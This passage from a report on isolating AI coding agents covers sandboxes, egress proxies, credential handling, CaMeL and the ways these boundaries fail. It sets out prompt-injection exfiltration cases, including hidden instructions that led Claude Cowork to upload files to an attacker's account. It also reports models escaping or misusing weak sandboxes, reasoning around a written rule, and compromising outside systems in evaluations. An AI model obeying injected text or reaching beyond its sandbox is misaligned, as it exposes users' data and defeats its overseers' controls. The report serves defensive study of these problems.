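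OpenAI stopped trying to avoid the need for administrator rights. During setup, Codex now creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and adds firewall rules that block all outgoing traffic from the offline one. Commands still have the write-restricted token but now run under one of these accounts. If the test script runs under the offline account, it cannot reach the attacker's server by ignoring its proxy settings, because the firewall blocks the connection.

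Windows normally stops one user from reading another's profile folder, so even simple file reads from the new sandbox accounts would often have failed. OpenAI wanted sandboxed commands to read as widely as the user can, so it had the setup program give these accounts read access to the developer's profile and other common folders. Without that access, the separate accounts could have kept the developer's keys out of reach.

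Windows also prevented Codex from reliably launching a restricted command as another user. Codex now starts a helper program under the sandbox account, and the helper creates a restricted token and launches the command. A separate setup program handles the work that needs administrator rights, so Codex can run without them.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists "unelevated" and "elevated" modes for Windows. If the unelevated mode still works as Wiesen describes, a hostile script can get around its network limits.

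### Sandlock: rules that change while a command runs

A fixed policy can be too broad for part of a task. For example, installing packages requires internet access, but the tests that follow may not. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux process sandbox that can change its rules between such steps.

Sandlock uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce rules known in advance, such as which folders a command may read. A separate supervisor process handles decisions that depend on what the command does. For example, when the command tries to connect to a server, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies the supervisor, which can refuse the call or make the connection on the command's behalf.

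The supervisor copies the destination address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. This prevents a well-known trick in which another thread in the command replaces the address in memory just after the check. The trick could work if the supervisor let the original call continue.

A program that uses Sandlock can also withdraw network access as soon as the test runner starts. In the SSH key example, this would stop the upload even if the package installer had been online a moment earlier. Sandlock denies access to files outside the folders its user has granted, so the script could not read the key unless the user had granted the folder containing it.

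A task can run in stages with different permissions. One stage might read private data without network access and pass its output to another stage that has network access but cannot read the data directly. The split does not check that output, so a hijacked first stage could still put a secret in it. Sandlock can also hold back file changes until the calling program keeps or discards them.

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, including attempts to read a forbidden file and connect to a server outside the allowlist, and Sandlock enforced its rules in all ten. The checks show that the basic rules work, but did not involve an attacker searching for a way out. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to each command's start-up time. It needs Linux 6.12 or later and will not run on an older kernel, so it never silently enforces weaker rules. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model and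 recommend small virtual machines when a shared machine runs hostile code from different customers.

### Containers and gVisor

A container uses namespaces and other kernel features to give a group of processes its own file tree and usually its own network. The container starts from an image, a prepared set of files that can include compilers and other tools. If the developer attaches only the project folder, the container has no copy of `~/.ssh`, so the test script can't steal the keys stored there.

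Gemini CLI can run inside Docker or Podman this way. It mounts the project at the same path as on the host, so tools that depend on full file paths still work. The container can't access other folders unless the user adds them, and added folders are read-only by default.

A development container, or dev container, holds a project's whole development environment. An editor such as VS Code opens the project inside it, so the agent, compiler and tests all run there. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish example containers with firewalls that allow connections only to listed destinations. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside such a container, a malicious project can still steal anything there, including Codex's own credentials.

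Containers on Linux share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can break the isolation. On a Mac, tools such as Docker Desktop run Linux containers inside a virtual machine because macOS does not have a Linux kernel. The virtual machine adds another boundary between the containers and the Mac, but the containers inside it still share a kernel.

Giving a container access to Docker can make it much less secure. Programs control Docker through the Docker socket, and Anthropic warns that allowing sandboxed commands to use this socket effectively gives them access to the host. Google tells users who already run Gemini CLI in a container to share the host's Docker socket with that container, so that Gemini CLI can start another container as the sandbox. The outer container then no longer protects the host from anything that can use the socket.

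Process sandboxes sometimes fail inside containers because Docker may block the namespaces they need. Claude Code has a weaker mode for this case, which Anthropic recommends only if something else provides the isolation. OpenAI suggests configuring the container to isolate the agent and turning off Codex's own sandbox.

gVisor puts another layer between a container and the host's kernel. As Docker explains, a component named the Sentry intercepts every system call that a program makes and handles most of them itself, using its own versions of Linux's file system, networking and memory management. If it needs the host's kernel, for instance to read from a disk, it sends a much more restricted request.

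gVisor gives a malicious program fewer ways to reach a flaw in the host's kernel, but a flaw in gVisor itself becomes more serious, as Pillar Security's *Your AI agent will run untrusted code now what* points out. Some build tools also run slowly or fail under gVisor because it does not behave exactly like Linux. Gemini CLI supports gVisor only on Linux, and the user has to install and select it. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers for code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat product.

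Sandboxes with stronger isolation do not always take longer to start. Wang and Zheng give approximate start-up times of 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, 300 for Docker without administrator rights, 200 for gVisor and 100 for Firecracker, a small virtual machine. Pillar Security reports about 90 milliseconds for one container service and 150 for a service that uses Firecracker. The choice of product seems to affect start-up time at least as much as the type of isolation does.

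### Virtual machines and Claude Cowork

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a hypervisor separates it from the host. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly because it includes few virtual devices. A program inside a virtual machine usually has to break out through the hypervisor to attack the host's kernel, which is harder than exploiting a kernel it shares with the host.

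The stronger boundary of a microVM can replace approval prompts. Docker Sandboxes, a free microVM product, runs Gemini CLI without these prompts by default and turns off Gemini CLI's built-in sandbox. Docker says the agent receives the project's configuration but not the user's personal configuration from the host.

Anthropic built Claude Cowork around a virtual machine because it did not expect Cowork's users to judge shell commands. A developer may recognise that `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in the current folder and its subfolders, but most office workers would not.

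The virtual machine uses Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS and Microsoft's equivalent on Windows. The only host files it can access are those in the folder the user has chosen and in a `.claude` folder. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would keep working if the agent gained full control inside the virtual machine.

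Claude originally ran inside the virtual machine as an ordinary Linux user and had no information that it was in a sandbox. Anthropic later moved the agent loop to the host, so Claude can still help the user troubleshoot if the virtual machine fails to start or crashes.

The program that manages the agent now runs on the host. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and servers the code that the agent runs can reach. That seems right for a malicious script, but the managing program processes text that an attacker may have written, so a flaw in it could do more damage than before.

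Anthropic also moved local MCP servers from the virtual machine to the host. They were hard to audit in the virtual machine and could break when it updated, and some needed databases or other programs on the host. Cowork now treats them like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine does not limit what they can do.

Cowork can attach a folder as read-only, writable, or writable with deletion blocked. It has to resolve symbolic links (files that point to another location) before it checks whether a path is allowed. Otherwise, a link inside the attached folder could lead to a private file elsewhere on the computer.

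### SideKernel: a virtual machine for everyday coding

Coding agents need more of the developer's environment than Cowork does, which makes a virtual machine less convenient. SideKernel is an open-source design meant to solve this problem for Claude Code on Macs. Running `sidekernel` in a project folder starts a temporary microVM with its own Linux kernel and attaches the folder to it. The microVM comes with Claude Code installed, and SideKernel copies in the developer's skills, plugins and agents.

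To bring in another file, the agent or the user runs a command inside the virtual machine, and the user must approve the request on the host. A proxy on the host supplies Claude's login, so code in the virtual machine cannot access the credentials after the first sign-in.

Prasakis accepts some risks for convenience. The agent can read, change or destroy anything in the attached folder. If a program in the virtual machine opens a network port, SideKernel automatically makes that port available on the Mac, so a developer can view a test website in a browser. A malicious program could use this to offer a harmful service to other programs on the Mac.

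Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM products using 23 tests, which mostly measured convenience, such as whether a sandbox can share files and keep installed packages. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. Prasakis built SideKernel, wrote the tests and scored the results. SideKernel has not had a formal security review. Developers also cannot use it to test native Mac apps, because it runs Linux.

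If the malicious test script runs in SideKernel, it finds no SSH key in the virtual machine's home folder. It can still read the project's source code and any passwords stored there. It can send them out unless the user has turned on SideKernel's network switch, which blocks all outgoing traffic except Claude's connection to Anthropic.

The script could also steal the SSH key if the developer had copied it into the virtual machine to let the agent push code to GitHub. Help Net Security points out that an agent with too many permissions still holds every key its user gave it, even inside a container or microVM. SideKernel lets users save their changes for later sessions, so a copied key could remain available to every project they open afterwards.

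## How are network access, credentials and tools restricted?

The main restrictions are limiting which servers an agent's commands can reach, keeping keys outside the sandbox, and giving tools and accounts narrow permissions. These work well against simple theft, such as a test script that uploads an SSH key to an unknown server, but less well when an attacker sends the data through a service the agent needs for its work.

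### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The attacker places instructions in the untrusted content, which can make the agent read private data and send it to the attacker. GitHub's official MCP server combined all three conditions in one tool. It could read both public issues, which anyone can file, and the user's private repositories, and it could create pull requests that exposed what it had read.

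An agent can leak stolen data inconspicuously by including it in the web address of an image it loads or a link it shows the user to click.

Removing any one of the three parts prevents this kind of theft, but a coding agent usually needs some of each:

| Part | Restrictions that reduce it | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Attach only the project folder, keep keys outside the sandbox, use accounts that can read little | The source code and any data the task needs |
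| Untrusted content | Turn off live web browsing, connect only vetted tools | Packages, bug reports and other people's code |
| A way to send data out | Turn off the network, allow only listed servers, limit the requests they accept | The model provider and any service the task needs |

Untrusted content is probably the hardest part to avoid, because almost every project includes other people's code. Willison lists leaks in more than a dozen products and says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route the data took. A vendor cannot do this for a user who combines tools from several sources through MCP, since one tool may read private files and another may post to a website.

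Some tasks need all three parts of the trifecta at once. An agent might read a stranger's bug report, fix the bug in a private repository and post a reply. Wang and Zheng conclude that confining a single process cannot break it in such cases, so Sandlock can split a task into stages with different permissions.

The trifecta also covers only data theft. An injected instruction can make an agent with write access to a database delete rows from it, even if the agent has no way to send anything to the attacker.

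### Egress control

Egress control restricts which requests may leave the sandbox and which network destinations they may reach. The strictest rule allows no connections, which is the default for commands in Codex. A user can turn network access on with one setting, but that setting alone lets commands reach any server. OpenAI provides a separate proxy that limits this traffic to an allowlist of domains. The proxy is off by default, so a user who turns on the network to install one package may allow much more than they intended.

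When a command requests a web address, the proxy checks the domain against the user's rules before allowing or refusing the connection. The allowlist starts empty, and a rule that denies a domain overrides any rule that allows it. By default, the proxy also protects local databases and internal company servers by blocking connections to the developer's own computer and private network, even if an allowed domain name points there. But commands can bypass a proxy unless the sandbox blocks direct connections, and OpenAI's first Windows sandbox could not block them.

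Allowlists contain domain names, but connections go to numerical addresses, and a domain's owner decides which address its name points to. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the name points to a harmless address when the proxy checks it and to a private one when the connection starts. Codex looks up each name and refuses private addresses, but OpenAI says this reduces the risk without eliminating it. Sandlock looks up each name once, at the start, and keeps using that address, so it cannot support rules that cover every subdomain of a site. Name lookups can also carry data out, and OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) records that the allowlist in Docker Sandboxes did not cover them.

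Codex Cloud, which runs on OpenAI's servers, has a setup phase that can use the internet and any secrets the user has configured, for example to install packages. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user allows internet access. By default, an agent that follows an injected instruction therefore has no access to the secrets or the internet. A malicious package could still steal the secrets during setup, when both are available.

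Codex has a separate setting for web search. By default, the agent searches an index of pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live ones, which makes it harder for an attacker to get the agent to read a new page. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. If the user runs Codex with full access, web search defaults to live results.

A list of permitted domains is a coarse control. Wang and Zheng note that an agent with a good reason to call OpenAI's API could reach an attacker's endpoint through the same permitted address. Sandlock can therefore also restrict requests by path and by HTTP method, the part of a request that indicates the type of operation. GET normally fetches data and POST submits it, so a rule could let an agent download packages from a library but not publish them. Docker says that Docker Sandboxes also has network rules that match the path and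 query in a web address.

Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can apply rules about a request's path or method only if it decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again. Programs in the sandbox also have to trust a certificate made for this purpose. Sandlock makes decryption optional and checks only the destination without it. Even a GET request can carry stolen data in its URL, although the attacker would need some way to see the requests that the server received.

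### How files left Claude Cowork through a permitted domain

Claude Cowork allowed connections to only a short list of domains, including `api.anthropic.com`, the address of Anthropic's own API. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published by the security company PromptArmor two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, describes how an attacker could use this domain to steal a user's files.

In the demonstration, the user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property files, then uploaded a Word document that appeared to be a skill, a set of instructions for a particular kind of task. The document also contained instructions in white, one-point text that a reader would almost certainly miss. When the user asked Cowork to analyse the files with the skill, Claude followed the hidden instructions.

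The hidden text contained instructions for Claude to upload the largest available file through Anthropic's file service, along with the attacker's API key for the upload. Cowork's proxy allowed the request because the domain was on the allowlist. The file, which contained financial details and parts of Social Security numbers, went to the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it. The user never had to approve anything.

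This demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In another test, PromptArmor got Claude Opus 4.5 to send out customer records in the same way. Anthropic lists the leak among the risks it missed. But according to PromptArmor, Johann Rehberger had already found the flaw in the claude.ai chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

Anthropic's fix checks whose credentials a request uses as well as its destination. A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects the attacker's key even though the key is valid. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the sandbox. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's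 request.

Anthropic now suggests treating an allowlist as a grant of capabilities that includes every function available at each listed domain. A developer might allow `github.com` so that an agent can download code. But the site also accepts uploads to any account for which the sender has a key, and an injected instruction can supply a key to the attacker's account. Public package libraries pose a similar risk if strangers can publish to them. A server where only the company's own staff can receive data is much safer to allow.

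### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

A stolen credential can remain useful long after the agent's session ends. Cowork therefore leaves the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords, and gives the virtual machine a separate token. This token lasts for one session and has fewer permissions than the user's credentials, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting them.

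Narrow, short-lived tokens limit what an attacker gains by stealing them. An attacker can do far less with a token that can read one repository for an hour than with a personal key that can change every repository until someone revokes it.

An agent may still have to use a service that accepts only a long-lived key. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how a proxy can supply such a key without putting it in the sandbox:

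1. The developer stores the real key on the host, normally in the keychain.
2. The agent receives a placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`.
3. When the agent sends a request, a proxy on the host checks whether it matches a service that the agent's configuration lists.
4. If it does, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

A malicious script that searches the sandbox finds only a placeholder for the real key, which is useless outside the sandbox. The real key still needs protection on the host. On Linux machines without a keychain, Docker Sandboxes stores keys in an ordinary file, and any program that can read the file can take them.

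LangChain, which makes software for building agents, uses a similar proxy for its sandboxes. Developers can give sandboxed code access to LangChain's own service by either passing on all the permissions they can delegate or listing specific ones.

For SSH keys, Docker Sandboxes connects the sandbox to the host's SSH agent, a program that holds private keys and signs requests with them. Code in the sandbox can request a signature but cannot copy the key.

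These arrangements prevent the agent from taking a key but not from using it. During a session, a hijacked agent can send requests to GitHub, and the proxy will add the developer's token to them, so the token's permissions matter as much as where the developer keeps it. Docker's built-in settings add the token to requests to GitHub's main site and to `gist.github.com`, where people share snippets of text. Docker also makes stored service keys available to every new sandbox unless the developer limits a key to one sandbox.

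### A flaw in the component that adds the key

The proxy that adds keys to requests has the developer's authority, but the code sending those requests may be hostile. That code can trick the proxy into misusing its authority, which is known as the confused deputy problem. For example, if the proxy adds a key to a request for the wrong server, that server receives the key.

Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* reports a flaw of this kind, which the researcher Peyton Kennedy found in Docker Sandboxes. The flaw involved third-party kits, which are packaged configurations for agents. When a kit first needs a credential, Docker asks the developer to approve its use with particular domains and records the answer. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), the proxy did not enforce the approved domains when it added the credential to a request. An attacker who controlled a kit could change the destination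 in an update, and the proxy would send the developer's real credential to the attacker's server.

Isolating the agent did not protect developers' API keys from a flaw in Docker sandboxes, because the keys never entered the sandbox. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic. An attack would have worked only if the developer had already approved the service and then launched a modified kit. The theft would have been hard to notice afterwards because the security logs did not show that the proxy had added a key. The flaw was rated medium severity, at 5.6 out of 10. It dated from version 0.43.0, and Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on November 30, 2026.

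stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists two other flaws in the same product's credential handling, both from October 2026. One could expose login tokens inside the sandbox. The other let sandboxed code add a key of its own to a request, which could send data to an attacker's account much as in the Cowork leak. In early November, Docker also tightened a related default, so the proxy no longer fills in a custom secret that has no listed destination.

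Limits on the token itself are useful because the service that issued it enforces them. If a token expires after an hour or can only read one repository, those limits still apply when the proxy on the developer's machine sends it to the wrong place.

### Permissions for tools

The same approach works for databases. If an agent only has to look up records, an administrator can give it a read-only account, and the database will refuse any deletion. Read-only access does not prevent the theft of private records, so the account should also be limited to the tables that the task needs.

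External tool servers are harder to restrict, since someone else writes the code and may also run it. A company can read the code of a local MCP server and stay on a version it has checked, but the operator of a remote server can change it at any time after the user has approved it. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its directory and advises users to try any others on fake data first.

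Codex always requires approval for a call to an MCP tool labelled as destructive. This helps prevent accidents with honestly labelled tools, but the tool's developer supplies the label, and a malicious developer could leave it out. Limiting the permissions of the account that the tool uses is safer. Wang and Zheng also suggest running each tool call in its own sandbox, so that a tool that only reformats files, for example, would have no network access.

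Even a well-made tool can return text written by an attacker, so Claude Code and Cowork send tool calls through proxies, where a classifier can inspect the results before they reach the model. Anthropic prefers this to checking the logs later because, once an injected instruction has made the agent send data out, that transfer appears in the log only as a successful, authorised request.

None of these limits helps if the developer turns it off, so companies can set some of them centrally. In Codex, an administrator can apply network rules even if the user has not turned on the proxy, restrict who or what may review approval requests, and set a review policy that overrides the user's own. Cowork lets administrators list the folders users may attach and choose which local MCP servers they can run. These settings apply only to their own product, so a developer who installs a different agent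 gets that agent's defaults unless the company also controls what software people can install.

### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

An agent may need to read confidential documents and send email for the same job. Whether an email is harmful can depend on where the recipient's address came from, which the restrictions described so far do not record. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), a design that tracks the origin of each piece of data and uses ordinary code to decide what the agent may do with it.

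CaMeL builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. If the quarantined model summarises a web page, the privileged model receives a reference to the summary instead of its text, and can use that reference to have the system display the summary.

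An injected instruction then cannot change the plan, but it can still change the data the plan uses. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes an example from the DeepMind researchers in which a user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The user says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the agent would then send the document to the attacker while still following the plan.

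CaMeL handles this request in four steps:

1. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program opens the notes, asks the quarantined model for the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and with who may read it.
3. When the program computes a new value from existing ones, the new value inherits their tags. The address came from the notes, so if the notes are untrusted, the address is too.
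4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. An email policy might allow known addresses and ask the user about any others.

If the program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, their tags combine like this:

*sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)*

*readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)*

A summary of two files therefore has both as sources, and only people who may read both may read the summary. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the policies as Python functions that run when a tool is called, because some of the facts they need may not exist earlier. A policy does not involve a language model, so the wording of the notes cannot override it. The attacker can change the address but not the tag that marks it as untrusted.

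A process sandbox cannot make the same check, because the kernel can record that a program read a file and later sent data to a mail server, but not which part of that data came from the file and which from the user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. Sandlock's stages have the same limitation, so Wang and Zheng consider tracking the origin of data a useful addition.

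*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injection attacks in a test on AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. This is strong evidence for the design, but AgentDojo mostly involves tasks such as email, banking and travel bookings. CaMeL suits coding less well because its privileged model has to plan without reading untrusted content, and a coding agent often has to read a file or an error message before it can decide what to do next.

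The Cowork attack shows the same difficulty. If CaMeL had treated the Word document purely as data, the hidden text could not have added an upload to the plan, but the user wanted Claude to follow the document's instructions. Projects often contain instructions for coding agents too, and someone has to decide whether to trust those instructions before the agent starts.

An interpreter can tag the whole output of a shell command like `npm test` as untrusted, but it cannot trace each line to the file it came from. *Flowsh* (2026) proposes a shell for agents that controls information flow.

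CaMeL's restricted Python also prevents agents from defining their own functions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) offers an alternative, TACIT, in which agents write programs in Scala 3. The compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects code that could leak data marked as classified.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents and describes two gaps in the original. The first is that a program's decisions can reveal information about the data they depend on. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an untrusted email asks for a quick reply. If the email doesn't ask for one, `urgent` stays "no" and the interpreter may still tag it as trusted, although its value depends on the email. The second is that CaMeL retries failed steps, and the pattern of failures can reveal information about the data that the policy protects.

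Somebody also has to write and update the policies. The DeepMind researchers accept that this is a burden and that it is difficult to balance security against user fatigue. If a policy asks the user about every unfamiliar address, CaMeL could end up relying on approvals from tired users, as an ordinary coding agent does.

CaMeL also needs containment. The interpreter checks only the tool calls that pass through it, so a program that can open its own network connection can send data out without the interpreter checking the tags.

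## How do boundaries fail?

In most of the failures that vendors and researchers have described, the limits took effect too late, somebody granted an exception, or the harm didn't require crossing the boundary; nobody broke the operating system's sandbox. Vendors can fix many of these flaws once and test the fix, but granting exceptions and preventing harm inside the workspace still depend on somebody's judgement.

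### Boundaries that are not yet in place

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code shows a prompt asking whether they trust the folder. Nothing in the folder should run before they accept. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that broke this rule. In the most direct case, a developer downloads a repository to review a pull request, and the repository contains a settings file that defines a hook. Claude Code read project settings at startup, before it showed the prompt, so the hook ran before the developer accepted.

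*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) probably describes the same three flaws, which the security company Check Point made public in February 2026. Two of them, jointly scored 8.7 out of 10 for severity, let a project run commands or start its own tool servers. The third, scored 5.3, let a project's settings redirect Claude Code's traffic, including login tokens, before the user had any warning.

Anthropic fixed each case by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it reads or runs anything in the project's settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration or accepting a connection from the same computer with as much caution as a request from the internet. Codex may similarly start in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder, depending on the setup.

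The fix still depends on how the user answers the prompt. Someone reviewing a stranger's pull request may accept the prompt just to get started, and the project's hooks then run with that person's full access. Starting Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine is safer because a hostile hook then runs inside it too.

Sometimes a boundary is missing for a whole session. In four incidents, Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet connection but did have one, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic did not find one of these incidents, from January 2026, until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the group of transcripts that contained it. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases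 as serious.

These were security evaluations, but a developer setting up an ordinary coding session can make the same mistake with a firewall rule or a container setting. Developers can check by trying to open a web page from inside the sandbox before the work starts, which takes much less effort than searching transcripts afterwards. OpenAI provides a command that runs any program under Codex's sandbox, so users can test its limits.

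### Files that programs outside the sandbox act on

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that, over several months, Pillar Security found ways for four coding agents to affect the computer outside their sandboxes. The agents wrote files that trusted programs outside the sandboxes later used.

This kind of flaw exists because the agent shares the project folder with the developer's editor, Git and build tools, and some settings files there determine what those tools run. Restricting the agent's writes to the workspace does not help if a program outside the sandbox then acts on one that the agent has changed.

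One remedy is to make such files read-only, even inside the workspace. Codex does this for everything in the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, gives the general principle that an untrusted component must not be able to tamper with the parts of a system that enforce its limits. Those parts include the policy, so an agent should not be able to edit its own permission rules.

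A denylist of protected files is complete only if whoever writes it knows every file that another program might act on. A new editor extension can add one that nobody has listed. The list also cannot include ordinary source code, because the agent must be able to change it. If the developer runs the agent's new tests from a normal terminal, those tests run with the developer's privileges.

According to The Next Web, Pillar Security says an agent's blast radius includes anything the agent can write that the host later trusts. By that standard, the blast radius of most coding agents on a laptop includes the laptop itself, regardless of their sandbox settings.

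Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reports the researchers' conclusion that a sandbox protects the host only if all the software outside it treats the agent's files as untrusted. The simplest way to achieve this is to move that software inside the sandbox, as a dev container does if it has no access to the Docker socket. Vendors have fixed most of the individual flaws, but Google left two unpatched because it considered them hard to exploit.

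### Exceptions

Protecting more files means the agent needs more exceptions. Git stores each commit in the `.git` folder, so if that folder is read-only, an agent cannot commit its work without leaving the sandbox. Each time it asks to leave, a tired user or a misled reviewer might wrongly approve the request.

Repeated requests give a hijacked agent more chances to get a harmful exception approved. In Anthropic's test with paid testers, auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands. If an agent requested three harmful exceptions and each had an independent 11% chance of approval, it would get at least one about 30% of the time. The real figure may be lower, because a reviewer that has refused one request will probably refuse a similar one. The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so an agent would usually have needed only one request to get their approval.

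The most reliable remedy is to allow no exceptions. OpenAI lets users turn off Codex's approval prompts while keeping the sandbox on, so the agent does what it can within the limits. Users can also choose to see some kinds of request and have the rest rejected automatically. Some tasks fail as a result, and the developer has to finish them or change the settings.

A company can make this choice for its staff. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives example settings that allow only the read-only and workspace-write modes, so no developer can switch to full access. The settings also make the whole `~/development` folder writable. That should reduce requests, but it also lets an agent working on one project damage all the others in that folder.

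The system should refuse any remaining exceptions when an error occurs during review. If Codex's Auto-review times out or returns an answer Codex cannot read, the action does not run. This prevents a technical fault from letting an action through, but it does not help when the reviewer works normally and makes the wrong decision.

Some exceptions are permanent and nobody reviews them. Claude Code used to require approval for many commands that could send data to unfamiliar servers, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a network-testing command on its approved list that could send data out through a name lookup. A sandbox that blocks all of a command's network traffic, including name lookups, prevents this kind of leak even if the command was wrongly approved.

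Anthropic recommends matching the strength of isolation to how well users can supervise the agent. If most users lack the expertise to judge an exception, it recommends that administrators set an absolute boundary that is always on. But expert developers also approve requests without looking closely, so expertise is a weak reason to let them grant exceptions that allow the most damaging kinds of access.

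### Home-made and established parts

Across Anthropic's products, the hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable, but the company's own allowlist proxy failed and let files leave Claude Cowork. Anthropic says the standard parts held up because they have faced well-resourced attackers since long before AI agents existed. The flaw in Docker Sandboxes that exposed developers' keys was also in newer code, the proxy that adds credentials to requests.

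Several vendors can make the same mistake in their own code. Plugin marketplaces can tie a plugin to a reviewed version so that its developer cannot quietly replace it with a malicious one. In September 2026, the security company AIR Security reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI never verified that the code they installed matched the reviewed version (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*).

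Anthropic's rule is sensible, but it rests on a few incidents at one company rather than a comparison of failure rates. Newer parts may also fail more because their task is harder. gVisor handles system calls, whose correct behaviour Linux defines in detail, while Anthropic's proxy had to allow requests to Anthropic's API without letting an agent use somebody else's account. A standard network filter that checked only the destination would have failed in the same way.

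Established sandbox components also fail. Many agent sandboxes rely on containers run by runc, which had a flaw that let programs escape. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) confirmed this against the US government's vulnerability database. A flaw in such a widely used component exposes many products at once, though a single patch can protect them all.

A team that builds a sandbox can therefore use established parts for isolation and focus its reviews on the code that connects them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends keeping any custom enforcement code small, so that there is less to review and attack. Anthropic focused on its newer parts before it launched code execution in claude.ai, but its most consequential incident still came from its proxy.

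### Models that leave a weak sandbox

A model may use a flaw in its sandbox to finish a task, even when no attacker is involved. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests for this by giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placing something outside the sandbox that would help finish the task.

*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes a test that used 26 flawed sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions could add pressure, such as urgency, but never told the model to leave the sandbox or gave it permission to use anything outside it. A stronger sandbox surrounded each flawed one to protect real systems. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

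Newer models can be much better at staying within a sandbox. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

Recent models still often probe weak boundaries but rarely misuse what is behind them. In Siren, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they used something there without reasonable authorisation, which Anthropic calls misaligned use, in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The rate of misaligned use for Mythos 5 was 25.8%, as Loupia (2026) also reports in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*.

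Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting, so these percentages do not measure how often models leave sandboxes in ordinary work. Behaviour in real use could also be worse than in the test. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic does not fully know why the newer models improved, though it thinks training them to respect limits may have helped.

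Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the attempts fell to about 2% of scenarios or less. 杨 reports that adding auto mode and a tool for reporting flaws eliminated misaligned use in five models and reduced it to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

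But a prompt cannot enforce anything, and Opus 5 has already reasoned its way around a written rule against fetching web pages. Anthropic says these measures do not replace correctly configuring and patching a sandbox. The reporting tool could help with both, because someone can fix a flaw once a model reports it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure. They compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The paper advises designers to assume the model may attack the sandbox, and to make every interface the model can reach withstand hostile use.

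### Harm inside the workspace

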